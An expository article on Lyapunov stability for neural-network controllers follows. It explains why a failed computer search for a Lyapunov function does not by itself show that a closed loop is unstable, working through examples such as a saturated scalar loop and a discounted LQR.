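# What a failed search for a Lyapunov function shows about a neural controller

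## Stability, instability and Lyapunov functions

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a machine or a process. Its input is the current state, which for a drone means its position, its tilt, and how fast each is changing. Its output sets the motors. Control engineers call the machine the plant, and the plant and controller together the closed loop. At a minimum, the closed loop should settle at its goal. A drone, for example, should reach a hover and return to it after a gust.

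The standard way to prove this comes from the 1892 doctoral thesis of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Most nonlinear systems have no known formula for their trajectories, and Lyapunov's method doesn't need one. It needs only a function of the state that behaves like the energy of a body with friction: zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. Finding such a function, called a Lyapunov function, proves that the system settles. Computers now search for these functions, but a search can fail to find one. Whether that failure reflects a problem with the controller or only with the search depends on what "stable" and "unstable" mean, and on the direction of the implication in Lyapunov's theorem.

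### The closed loop and its equilibrium

Let x_k be the state at step k, a list of n numbers, and let f be the rule by which the plant moves from one state to the next under a control input u. A controller π with fixed weights sets u_k = π(x_k), which gives

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k)) = g(x_k).

The shorthand g for the closed-loop map comes from *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a program that proves inequalities about neural networks. In continuous time, the loop is ẋ = f(x, π(x)), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. In both discrete and continuous time, the starting state determines the whole trajectory because the weights no longer change and the model contains no noise.

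An equilibrium is a state that the loop never leaves, which means g(x*) = x* in discrete time and zero velocity in continuous time. The goal must be an equilibrium, and for convenience we can shift the coordinates so that it sits at 0. A nonlinear loop can have other equilibria, and these matter a good deal.

### Stable, attractive, asymptotically stable

Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, give the usual definition of stability. The equilibrium 0 is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

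‖x_0‖ < δ implies ‖x_k‖ < ε for all k ≥ 0.

The tolerance ε is chosen first and can be as small as we like. Stability requires that, for each ε, there is a starting distance δ such that any trajectory starting within δ of 0 stays within ε of it. The state need not reach 0 or even approach it. For example, a frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable in this sense because a small push produces only a small swing, even though the swing continues forever.

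Convergence is a separate property from stability. In his lecture slides, Pellegrino (2023) calls an equilibrium attractive if, for some η > 0, every trajectory that starts within η of it converges to it. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is both stable and attractive.

Exponential stability is asymptotic stability with a guaranteed rate of convergence. It requires constants c and λ > 0 such that ‖x_k‖ ≤ c‖x_0‖e^(−λk) for every initial state x_0 close enough to the equilibrium. The scalar loop x_{k+1} = x_k − x_k³ is asymptotically stable at 0 but doesn't meet this bound, because its convergence rate falls to zero as the state approaches 0. The state shrinks by 1% in one step from 0.1, but by only 0.01% in one step from 0.01.

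The region of attraction is the set of all starting states whose trajectories converge to the equilibrium. When it is the whole state space, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. Bof and colleagues observe that no other equilibrium can then exist. A trajectory starting at a second equilibrium would stay there and never converge to the first.

Sources define stability differently. Stanford's course notes *Basic Lyapunov theory* (2009) define asymptotic stability by convergence alone. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) uses "Lyapunov stable" for a system whose trajectories converge from a whole region. These differences matter because some systems satisfy the convergence definition but not the two-part one.

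### What "unstable" denies

An equilibrium is unstable if it is not stable, which means that for some tolerance ε, no δ works. At any distance from the equilibrium, however small, some trajectory starts within that distance and is at least ε away at some later step. This is a weaker condition than the word "unstable" suggests. The trajectory may come back and need not grow without bound, and trajectories that start near it may stay close to the equilibrium.

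Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, have an example in which every trajectory but one ends at an unstable equilibrium. In polar coordinates the system is

ṙ = r(1 − r), θ̇ = sin²(θ/2).

The radius tends to 1 and the angle never decreases, stopping only at θ = 0, so every trajectory except the one at the origin converges to the point r = 1, θ = 0. But a trajectory that starts on the circle at a small positive angle must go all the way round to get back to that point. However small the initial angle, it passes the far side of the circle, two units away. The equilibrium is therefore attractive but unstable, even though no trajectory diverges. Under the Stanford definition, it still counts as asymptotically stable.

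Divergence is a much stronger condition, in which a trajectory grows without bound or leaves the permitted states for good. The frictionless pendulum is not asymptotically stable, because it never comes to rest, but it is neither unstable nor divergent. "Not asymptotically stable" therefore covers behaviour ranging from a harmless small oscillation to a crash.

Engineers also claim that a controller is stable on a region D, meaning that every trajectory starting in D converges to the goal. One start in D that doesn't converge refutes this claim, even if the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Dai and colleagues verified Lyapunov conditions for a neural controller of a planar quadrotor, using a learned model of its dynamics, over a box of states around hover. They then simulated the original equations of motion from 10,000 random starts in a somewhat larger box, and the controller failed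 from 4 of them. Those four starts refute, as far as a finite simulation can, the claim that the controller works on the whole larger box. They don't refute the claim that hover is asymptotically stable, which concerns only starts close enough to hover.

### Lyapunov's theorem

Take a closed box B with the goal 0 in its interior, and suppose the closed-loop map g is continuous, as it is when a ReLU network drives a continuous plant. Let V be a continuous function on B, pick a level ρ > 0, and call the set S = {x in B : V(x) ≤ ρ} a sublevel set of V. The Lyapunov conditions in discrete time are

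- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in B;
- V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0 in S;
- g(x) lies in B for every x in S.

If they hold, 0 is asymptotically stable and S lies inside its region of attraction. The proof is short.

Trajectories cannot leave S. If x is in S, then g(x) is in B and V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) ≤ ρ, so g(x) is in S too. Li and colleagues prove invariance this way. The same argument works for every level c below ρ, so trajectories cannot leave the smaller sublevel sets either.

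To prove stability, we choose a level of V to suit the tolerance ε. Let m be the smallest value of V on the part of B at distance ε or more from 0. This value is positive because V is continuous and positive on that closed and bounded set. Let c be a positive level below both m and ρ. Every state in B with V(x) ≤ c is then closer to 0 than ε. Since V is continuous and V(0) = 0, all states within some distance δ of 0 have V(x) ≤ c. A trajectory that starts there keeps V(x) ≤ c, so it stays within ε of 0.

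To prove convergence, consider any trajectory that starts in S. The values V(x_k) never increase or become negative, so they approach some limit v ≥ 0. Suppose v > 0. Then the whole trajectory stays in the part of S where V ≥ v, a closed and bounded set that does not contain 0. On that set the drop V(x) − V(g(x)) is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value γ > 0. V would then fall by at least γ at every step and eventually become negative, which contradicts V ≥ 0. So v = 0, and since V is small only near 0, the state converges to 0.

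The condition that g(x) stays in B is easy to overlook. A discrete-time trajectory can jump over the edge of a region without landing on it, which a continuous-time trajectory cannot do. The proof by Bof and colleagues, adapted from a continuous-time text, does not address this possibility. Their local theorem still holds, because continuity keeps the next state near 0 when the present one is near enough. Continuity gives no such guarantee for a sublevel set of a stated size, so the condition has to be checked there. For a related reason, Dai and colleagues warn that the box on which they verify their conditions is not itself a region of attraction. V may fall throughout the box while a trajectory that starts in one corner leaves through a side, and the conditions have not been verified outside the box. They therefore report the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box.

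In continuous time the decrease condition becomes V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0 for x ≠ 0, where ∇V is the gradient of V, so V must now be differentiable. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) gives the corresponding result: a bounded sublevel set on which V̇ is negative away from the equilibrium lies inside the region of attraction. If a box cuts off part of the sublevel set, the velocity must also not point outward along the cut. For the result to hold globally, V must grow to infinity with distance from the equilibrium, because otherwise a trajectory could go to infinity while V kept decreasing.

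Proving exponential stability requires stronger conditions on V. Peet uses a continuous-time version with bounds β‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ α‖x‖². In discrete time, the condition V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1, gives V(x_k) ≤ (1 − κ)^k V(x_0). Together with the quadratic bounds, this implies ‖x_k‖ ≤ √(α/β)·(1 − κ)^(k/2)·‖x_0‖, which is an exponential bound.

Several texts, including the one by Dahleh and colleagues, also call V a Lyapunov function if it never increases. Such a function proves stability but not convergence. For example, the energy of the frictionless pendulum stays constant along every swing. The strict version matters for a neural controller with a goal to reach because it proves that the loop settles.

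### Which way the theorem runs

By the theorem, an equilibrium is asymptotically stable if a Lyapunov function exists for it. It follows that if the equilibrium is not asymptotically stable, no Lyapunov function exists. The theorem does not imply that the equilibrium is unstable if no Lyapunov function exists, let alone if nobody has found one. In a university handout, Schmidt warns beside the theorem that instability does not follow when a candidate (a proposed function) fails the conditions.

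One failed Lyapunov candidate does not show that a loop is unstable. Suppose a linear loop maps the state (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁ + 2x₂, 0.5x₂). The second component halves at every step and the first eventually decays too, so every trajectory converges to 0. The obvious candidate V = x₁² + x₂² still fails, because the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) raises V from 1 to 4.25. The candidate V = x₁² + 8x₂², which gives the second component more weight, works. The same step lowers it from 8 to 6, and a short calculation shows that it decreases from every state other than 0.

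A failed search for a Lyapunov function does not by itself show that a system is unstable. If the search covered only a limited class of functions, a Lyapunov function may still exist outside that class. Even a proof that none exists must be combined with a converse theorem, which guarantees a Lyapunov function for every asymptotically stable system of a given kind. Together they show only that the system is not asymptotically stable, which is a weaker conclusion than instability and much weaker than divergence.

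### A saturated scalar loop

Consider a plant with a single number as its state, x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k + u_k. Left alone it grows by half at every step. The controller tries to cancel most of this with u = −x, but its actuator can push by at most 1 in either direction, so the closed loop is

x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k − clip(x_k, −1, 1),

where clip cuts its argument off at −1 and 1. This is a neural controller, if a very small one. With ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), the function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1 equals −1 below −1, x between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1, which is exactly clip. Nor is the cut-off artificial: Dai and colleagues clamp the outputs of their controller networks to the actuator limits in the same way.

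Between −1 and 1 the loop is x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k, so the state halves at every step and 0 is exponentially stable. Above 1 the loop is x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k − 1, and below −1 it is x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k + 1. Solving 1.5x − 1 = x gives a second equilibrium at x = 2, where the controller's largest possible input just cancels the plant's growth of 0.5 × 2 = 1. By symmetry, there is a third at −2. The candidate V = x² behaves as follows:

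| State x | Next state | V(x) | V at next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.5625 |
| 1.9 | 1.85 | 3.61 | 3.4225 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.1 | 2.15 | 4.41 | 4.6225 |

For x above 1, the next state 1.5x − 1 is positive, and it is smaller than x precisely when x < 2. So V falls at every state with 0 < |x| < 2 and at no other. Every start with |x| < 2 lies in a sublevel set x² ≤ ρ with ρ < 4, to which the theorem applies, so the certified set is |x| < 2. This is the whole region of attraction, because 2 and −2 are fixed points and starts beyond them move outward. From 2.1, for example, the state moves to 2.15, 2.225 and 2.3375, and its distance above 2 grows by half at each step. Retraining would not help, because no controller with the same limit on its push can stop the state from moving outward once it is beyond 2.

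Tedrake works through a similar system in continuous time, ẋ = −x + x³. For V = x²/2, the derivative is V̇ = −x² + x⁴, which is negative exactly when 0 < |x| < 1. The region of attraction is again the whole open interval between two unstable equilibria.

Now suppose an engineer searches for a Lyapunov function V on all of [−3, 3]. At x = 2 the next state is also 2, so V(g(2)) = V(2) for every V, and strict decrease is impossible. The search must therefore fail, even with a larger network for V, more time or a better verifier. It would be a mistake to conclude from this failure that the goal is unstable, since the loop behaves very well near 0, or that the search was weak, since no Lyapunov function exists on [−3, 3].

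The result here depends on how the decrease condition is stated. Li and colleagues caution that requiring decrease over an entire box is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists, and they require it only where V(x) < ρ. If we keep the box [−3, 3] and V = x², and set ρ = 3.9 with a required drop of 1% per step, every state with |x| below about 1.97 meets the condition and its successor stays in the box. The same controller then passes verification.

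## What a failed search for a Lyapunov function reports

The saturated loop fails a search on all of [−3, 3] but passes when the decrease condition applies only to a smaller set. The failed run alone may not support the inference that no Lyapunov function exists, or the further inference that the controller is therefore unstable.

A failed search shows that no Lyapunov function exists only if the search was guaranteed to find one if it existed, and most searches have no such guarantee. A program searches within a template, which is a fixed class of functions such as quadratics or neural networks of a given size. It imposes the Lyapunov conditions on one region, often in a stricter form than the theorem needs, and stops when its time runs out. The loop is then uncertified, which means only that nobody has found a Lyapunov function for it so far. Calling the loop uncertifiable means claiming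 that no Lyapunov function exists, and that claim must specify the template and the region.

Even if no Lyapunov function exists, the loop isn't necessarily unstable. With a converse theorem, nonexistence rules out only asymptotic stability, and only if it holds on every neighbourhood of the goal, however small. For the saturated loop, it holds only on regions that contain 2 or −2.

How much a failed search shows therefore depends on what the program returned. Engineers say a search has failed when a verifier finds a counterexample to a candidate, a training loss stays above zero, the search produces new candidates endlessly, a verifier runs out of time, or a solver reports that a set of matrix inequalities has no solution. A genuine counterexample rules out the candidate, a timeout rules out nothing, and some infeasibility results rule out an entire template.

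### A counterexample to a candidate

Many tools for neural controllers pair two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner computes a candidate Lyapunov function from a finite set of sample states, and the verifier looks for a state where the candidate violates a Lyapunov condition. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and computes a new candidate. Computer scientists call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS.

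Counterexamples are a normal part of a successful run. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates its version of the search on the system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, which is asymptotically stable at the origin. The program looks for a small neural Lyapunov function on a disc of radius 100. The verifier refutes the first two candidates, each at a single state, and proves the third. Stopping after two rounds would have left two counterexamples and no certificate, even though the system is stable.

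A counterexample concerns one function at one state, and in discrete time it concerns a single step. It need not be the start of a failing trajectory, one that never converges to the goal. The linear loop from the previous section, for which the squared norm failed, shows this. Its matrix is

A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]].

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, and a discrete-time linear loop converges from every starting state when all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. Starting from (0, 1), the squared norm rises from 1 to 4.25 on the first step, falls to 4.06, 2.27, 1.004 and 0.39 over the next four, and then keeps falling. The state (0, 1) therefore rules out the squared norm as a Lyapunov function, even though the trajectory from that state converges.

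A learner can use the same counterexample to narrow its search. A general quadratic candidate has the form V = ax₁² + 2bx₁x₂ + cx₂². For V to fall on the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), its coefficients must satisfy 4a + 2b < 0.75c. The squared norm, with a = c = 1 and b = 0, violates this inequality, while the working candidate from the previous section, with c = 8, satisfies it. This one state rules out every quadratic that gives too little weight to x₂, so the learner can exclude them all from the rest of the search.

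### Spurious counterexamples and the excluded ball

Some reported counterexamples don't violate the Lyapunov conditions. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, verify their candidates with dReal, a solver that can handle sines, exponentials and the tanh function of their networks. They use it to search the domain for a state at which V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0. If the solver returns "unsat", no such state exists. If it returns "δ-sat", some state satisfies a relaxed version of the formula, in which each inequality may fall short by a small amount δ. That state may violate the conditions or only come close to violating them.

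Near misses are unavoidable around the equilibrium, because V and V̇ both approach zero there. For example, the stable system ẋ = −x has the Lyapunov function V = x², with V̇ = −2x². The relaxed condition −2x² ≥ −δ holds for every state with x² ≤ δ/2. With δ = 0.001, that includes every state within about 0.02 of the equilibrium. A smaller δ shrinks this set but never empties it, so the solver returns δ-sat even for a valid Lyapunov function.

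Chang and colleagues avoid this by cutting a small ball out of the domain, so that the solver considers only states with x₁² + … + x_n² ≥ ε. In the one-dimensional example, the relaxed formula then requires x² ≥ ε − δ and x² ≤ δ, which is impossible once ε exceeds 2δ. They advise choosing δ much smaller than ε. The procedure adds any remaining spurious counterexamples to the training set. These cannot make a wrong certificate pass, but they can keep the search from finishing. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate warn in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) that their procedure, which also uses dReal, may never stop even when the candidate is valid.

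Excluding the ball weakens what a successful search proves, because trajectories may reach the ball and then circle inside it without converging. Chang and colleagues accept this because they consider disturbances of that size physically unimportant. Abate and colleagues object that such a proof gives only "practical" stability. They use polynomial activation functions so that their solver can check the conditions right up to the equilibrium.

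A ReLU controller allows a simpler remedy. In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) study plants whose dynamics consist of affine pieces, meaning linear maps plus constants. A ReLU network is also piecewise affine, so the closed loop is exactly linear in some polytope around the equilibrium. They choose an excluded ball small enough to fit inside that polytope and check the eigenvalues of the linear piece. In the saturated loop, the piece around 0 is x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k. Its only eigenvalue, 0.5, has magnitude less than 1, so the loop is stable near 0.

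Sometimes the violations inside the ball are real. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) excludes a ball around the goal because controllers trained by reinforcement learning often settle near the goal rather than on it. The goal is then not an equilibrium, so no function can be zero there, positive elsewhere and decreasing, because the first step away from the goal raises it. A search that included the ball would rightly fail, even though the controller might be accurate enough for its task.

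### A training loss above zero

A learner that trains a neural network needs a number to minimise. Chang and colleagues use what they call the Lyapunov risk. For sample states x₁, …, x_N it is

(1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(x_i)) + max(0, V̇(x_i))] + V(0)².

Each term measures the violation of one Lyapunov condition, so a true Lyapunov function has zero risk. Therefore, if the smallest risk achievable in a template were positive, the template would contain no Lyapunov function.

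Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the risk locally until it makes no more progress or reaches its training limit, so it can stop above that smallest value. A positive loss at that point describes only one network, and training from a different starting point might have led to a better one. Chang and colleagues, who train the controller together with V, found good controllers hard to learn from random initial weights, so they start from a controller designed for the linearised plant.

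A loss of zero isn't proof either. The function that is zero everywhere has risk zero, and so does a function that satisfies the conditions at every sample but violates them in between. In some loss functions, zero doesn't even mark the boundary between satisfying and violating the conditions. Abate and colleagues give samples that satisfy the conditions a small negative loss, so the total can be negative while one sample still violates a condition. They also count a sample as a violation if it satisfies a condition by less than a fixed offset. Long and colleagues penalise a function that falls by less than a chosen fraction, which is stricter than the theorem requires. With either loss, a valid Lyapunov function that decreases slowly can still be penalised.

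### Searches that run out of time

Abate and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their loop will end. Their timings show how much the outcome depends on settings unrelated to the system's stability. They varied the size of the network for V and the radius of the disc on which it had to work. A network with one hidden layer of 2 neurons succeeded in under 4 seconds at radius 100 but timed out at radius 500. With 50 neurons, the search succeeded at radius 500 in 12 seconds. With two hidden layers of 5 neurons each, it succeeded in 1.6 seconds at radius 10 but timed out at radius 100 and beyond. The successful runs at radius 500 prove that a Lyapunov function exists there, so every timeout in the comparison means that the search failed to find a function that exists.

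If the search loop never ends, it produces a growing list of refuted candidates, each with its own counterexample. If the verifier instead runs out of time on a single candidate, that candidate remains undecided. Such timeouts are to be expected, since Chang and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. Chen and colleagues represent each ReLU neuron by a variable that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. A controller with 50 neurons then has up to 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, and their solver has to rule out violations in all of them, though it can discard many at once.

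Whether a run ends in a certificate or a timeout may also depend on how many digits of each coefficient the program keeps. Edwards and colleagues report that training often yields coefficients as small as 10⁻⁸, which can slow the solver. Their program rounds the coefficients before the check, and the proof stays correct because it applies to the rounded function.

Computer scientists call a method sound if it never certifies an unstable system, and complete if it certifies every stable system in its scope. Edwards and colleagues built their program on Fossil, an earlier tool for synthesising Lyapunov functions, and they claim that their program is sound. They also report that dReal returns spurious counterexamples, which means the program isn't complete. A system it fails to certify may therefore be stable or unstable.

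### Infeasible inequalities: the discounted regulator

A semidefinite program looks for matrices that satisfy a set of linear matrix inequalities, where M ≥ 0 means that the symmetric matrix M has no negative eigenvalue. These problems are convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum as gradient descent can. Abate and colleagues still count such solvers as numerically unsound because they compute with finite precision. Except in borderline cases, "infeasible" means that the inequalities have no solution. Even then, the result may reveal nothing about the controller, as an example published by Postoyan and colleagues in 2017 and retold by Long and colleagues shows.

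The plant is x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k, which doubles its state at every step if left alone. The controller minimises the discounted cost

Σ γ^k (x_k² + u_k²),

where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Control engineers call this a discounted linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, and reinforcement learning uses discounts in the same way. A small γ makes future deviations cheap, so the optimal controller spends little effort on preventing them. If γ is small enough, it lets the state grow.

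The exact threshold takes only a few lines. The minimal cost from state x has the form Px², where P depends on γ. With q = γP, the standard equation for the optimal cost becomes

q² + (1 − 5γ)q − γ = 0,

and the optimal controller gives the closed loop x_{k+1} = 2x_k/(1 + q). The loop is stable when this factor is below 1, that is, when q > 1. At q = 1 the left side of the equation equals 2 − 6γ, which is negative exactly when γ > 1/3. The positive root q then lies above 1. So the loop is stable for γ > 1/3 and for no smaller value.

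Postoyan and colleagues certify stability differently, by looking for a Lyapunov function that is the sum of the optimal cost and another quadratic. They derive matrix inequalities that guarantee one exists. The discount doesn't appear in these inequalities. The unknowns include two positive numbers, ϖ and α, and each solution certifies stability for every discount above ϖ/(ϖ + α). Infeasibility at γ = 0.5 therefore means that no solution brings this fraction below 0.5. The best solutions bring it down to 0.8090.

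Long and colleagues relax the requirement that V fall at every step. Their two-step version requires a weighted average of V at the next two states to be lower than V at the current state. With the best weights, 1.54 and 0.46, this lowers the certified threshold to 0.6229.

| Discount γ | Closed-loop factor | Behaviour | One-step test | Two-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.08 | unstable | infeasible | infeasible |
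| 0.5 | 0.72 | stable | infeasible | infeasible |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | stable | infeasible | certified |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | stable | certified | certified |

The state shrinks to a tenth of its size in seven steps at γ = 0.5 and grows tenfold in thirty steps at γ = 0.3. Both tests give the same result for the two controllers.

The search fails at γ = 0.5 because the inequalities are sufficient for stability but far from necessary, not because the template is too narrow. The state is a single number, so every function in the template is a positive multiple of x². At γ = 0.5 all of these are Lyapunov functions, since x² shrinks to about 52% of its value at each step. At γ = 0.3 none of them is a Lyapunov function.

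The optimal cost itself shows where they lose precision. Let J(x) = Px² be this cost, ℓ the cost of the present step and x⁺ the next state. Since J(x) = ℓ + γJ(x⁺), the change in J over one step is

J(x⁺) − J(x) = [(1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ]/γ.

At γ = 0.5 we have J = 3.56x² and ℓ = 2.64x², so J falls by about 1.72x². The matrix inequalities work with cruder quantities. They use the undiscounted cost, 4.24x², in place of J. In the best case for this example, they also count only the x² part of ℓ, ignoring the cost of the control input, and do not divide ℓ by γ. What remains is the condition

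4.24 · (1 − γ)/γ < 1,

which holds exactly when γ > 0.8090. The left side is 4.24 at γ = 0.5 and 9.9 at γ = 0.3. Neither value is close to passing, although one of the two loops is comfortably stable.

Averaging over more steps brings the certified threshold closer to 1/3, and Long and colleagues use the same idea to search for certificates of trained neural policies. Their scalar example shows how repeated tests can be useful in practice, since a better test removes the failure at γ = 0.7 but no sound test can remove the one at γ = 0.3.

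With more than one state variable, the search can also fail because of the candidate function. In *Discounted LQR*, de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) study a plant with two state variables whose optimal loop is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above 0.12. At γ = 0 the controller does nothing and the plant settles by itself, since its eigenvalues are 0.97 and −0.97. One test in the literature amounts to checking whether the optimal cost decreases along trajectories, and it succeeds only for γ from 0.97 to 1. The optimal cost is therefore not a Lyapunov function for most of the stable range. A second sufficient test, which de Brusse and colleagues derive without constructing a Lyapunov function, succeeds from 0.30 upward. Both tests fail at γ = 0.05, where the loop is unstable, and at γ = 0.2, where it is stable.

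Their third test allows any quadratic correction to the optimal cost, even one that is negative in some directions, as long as the sum stays positive. The test therefore searches over all quadratics. Every stable linear loop has a quadratic Lyapunov function, so the test succeeds on exactly the stable range. A semidefinite solver returns "infeasible" for this test just as it does for the cruder ones, but here the result means that the linear loop is not asymptotically stable, because the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.

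### Searches that refute a whole template

For nonlinear loops, a few methods come close to this standard within a limited template. Chen and colleagues look for quadratic functions V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. For a fixed state x, the change in V over one step is linear in the entries of P, so each state gives one linear inequality on P, as (0, 1) did in the 2×2 example. The matrices that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex set.

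Their learner keeps track of the matrices P that no counterexample has excluded and takes a central point of that set as the next candidate. The verifier looks for the state with the largest violation. The new inequality from that state cuts through the set at or near its centre and removes a large part of it, which is why this is called a cutting-plane method. If no P satisfies the inequalities from the finitely many states collected so far, then no P satisfies them at every state, and the failed search proves that the loop has no quadratic Lyapunov function on the chosen region.

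A proof that no function in the template works can be correct even when the controller is stable. In the saturated loop on [−3, 3], a quadratic candidate is V = px² with p > 0. The largest violation occurs at the edge, where the state 3 moves to 3.5, and V can fall there only if 12.25p < 9p. No positive p satisfies this, so that one state rules out the whole template. On [−1.9, 1.9], every such V works. Chen and colleagues choose their region without knowing the region of attraction, which the search should help estimate, so choosing a region that is too large is an ordinary mistake.

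The method also doesn't always produce an answer. Chen and colleagues prove that it finds a Lyapunov function after finitely many rounds if the set of valid matrices contains a ball of some radius r. The bound on the number of rounds grows as n³/r², where n is the number of state variables. If the set is empty, or too thin to contain a ball, the theorem gives no bound. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, use a similar search that is guaranteed either to find valid parameters or to show that the set of valid parameters contains no ball of a given radius. They describe the second outcome as the absence of a Lyapunov function in the template, which slightly overstates the guarantee, because the set could be nonempty but too thin to contain such a ball.

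These failures are informative because the learning problem is convex. Hsieh and colleagues compare earlier CEGIS methods and list a guarantee of termination for those that reduce learning to a convex problem, such as searches over quadratics or over weighted sums of fixed polynomial terms. They list none for Fossil or for the method of Chang and colleagues, both of which train neural networks as Lyapunov functions. The weights that make a network a valid Lyapunov function don't generally form a convex set, so a linear cut could remove valid weights along with invalid ones.

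Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems*, get a definite answer from a much larger template. They study continuous-time systems that follow different linear dynamics in different parts of the state space. Their candidates are polyhedral functions, each the maximum of finitely many linear functions, and they put no limit on the number of pieces. Instead they limit how delicate the function may be:

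- its eccentricity, the ratio of the longest to the shortest radius of a level set, is at most ε;
- a straight step of duration θ along the system's velocity lowers it by at least an amount proportional to θδ and to the distance from the goal.

A function that meets these limits with a large δ has a wide safety margin.

The learner looks for a function that meets the limits at a finite set of states. Any polyhedral function that meets the limits everywhere would also meet them at those states, so if the learner's problem has no solution, no such function exists. The verifier checks only the ordinary Lyapunov conditions, which are weaker, and this difference guarantees that the search ends. A candidate that satisfies the ordinary conditions with a margin at one state also satisfies them at nearby states with the same dynamics. Each new counterexample must therefore lie at least a fixed distance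 from the earlier ones that share its dynamics, and only finitely many such states fit on the unit sphere.

Their running example is a system that rotates around the goal. Its trajectories shrink to about 53% of their size during the half-turn through the upper half-plane and grow by about 3% during the half-turn through the lower one, so they spiral inwards and the system is asymptotically stable. With ε = 10, θ = 1/4 and δ = 0.1, the search reports failure after 20 rounds, but when only δ is changed, to 0.05, it finds a Lyapunov function after 27.

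Berger and Sankaranarayanan state that when their method fails, either the system is unstable or any polyhedral proof of its stability needs a larger eccentricity or a smaller margin than the limits allowed. In the example, halving δ was enough to decide between the two. For an unstable system, the search would fail again at every smaller δ. Each failure would exclude more functions, but no finite number of failures would exclude all of them.

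## When a Lyapunov function must exist

According to Giesl and Hafstein's *Review on computational methods for Lyapunov functions* (2015), a converse theorem guarantees that a system with a certain kind of stability has a Lyapunov function that characterises that stability.

If no theorem guarantees that an asymptotically stable loop has a Lyapunov function, the loop might be stable without having one, so even an exhaustive search that found none would not settle whether the loop is stable. For a neural controller, whether such a theorem applies depends mainly on whether the closed-loop map is continuous.

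### Linear loops

Lyapunov proved the first converse theorem himself, for linear systems in continuous time. The discrete-time version, for the loop x_{k+1} = Ax_k, uses an equation named after the mathematician Stein. Choose any symmetric matrix Q with positive eigenvalues and look for a symmetric P that satisfies

AᵀPA − P = −Q.

A solution P with positive eigenvalues exists if and only if the loop is asymptotically stable (Kellett, 2015, *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*). The function V(x) = xᵀPx is then a Lyapunov function, because it falls by exactly xᵀQx at each step.

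This is a finite calculation with a definite answer. The discounted regulator of the previous section had a closed-loop factor of 0.72 at γ = 0.5 and 1.08 at γ = 0.3. With Q = 1, the equation for the first case is (0.72² − 1)P = −1, so P is about 2.1. In the second case P is about −6, and the negative value proves that the loop is not asymptotically stable.

### The sum of squared distances

When Q is the identity matrix, xᵀPx equals the sum of the squared norms of all the states on the trajectory from x. The same sum works for any exponentially stable loop with a continuous map g, linear or not. Let x_k be the state that the loop reaches from x after k steps, with x_0 = x, and define

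V(x) = ‖x_0‖² + ‖x_1‖² + ‖x_2‖² + …

For x close enough to 0, the exponential bound ‖x_k‖ ≤ c‖x‖e^(−λk) makes the terms shrink at least as fast as a geometric series, so the sum converges, and

‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ C‖x‖², where C = c²/(1 − e^(−2λ)).

The lower bound is the first term of the sum. Together, the bounds imply that V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. V is continuous because each term is continuous in x and the same geometric series bounds the terms for all nearby x.

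For the decrease condition, note that the trajectory from g(x) is the trajectory from x with its first state removed. Hence

V(g(x)) = V(x) − ‖x‖².

V falls by exactly the squared distance to the goal, ‖x‖², at every step. Since ‖x‖² is at least V(x)/C, V also falls by at least a fixed fraction 1/C of its value, which is the stronger condition that certifies exponential stability.

Consider again the matrix A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]], for which the squared norm failed as a candidate. With Q equal to the identity, the matrix equation reduces to three linear equations in the entries of P, whose solution is

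P = [[4/3, 16/9], [16/9, 356/27]] ≈ [[1.333, 1.778], [1.778, 13.185]].

The squared norms along the trajectory from (0, 1) add up to 13.185, which is the value of V at that point. The first step leads to (2, 0.5) and removes the initial state's squared norm of 1 from the sum, so V falls to 12.185. The squared norm rises on that step because it measures only the current state, while V at (0, 1) already includes the squared norms of all later states.

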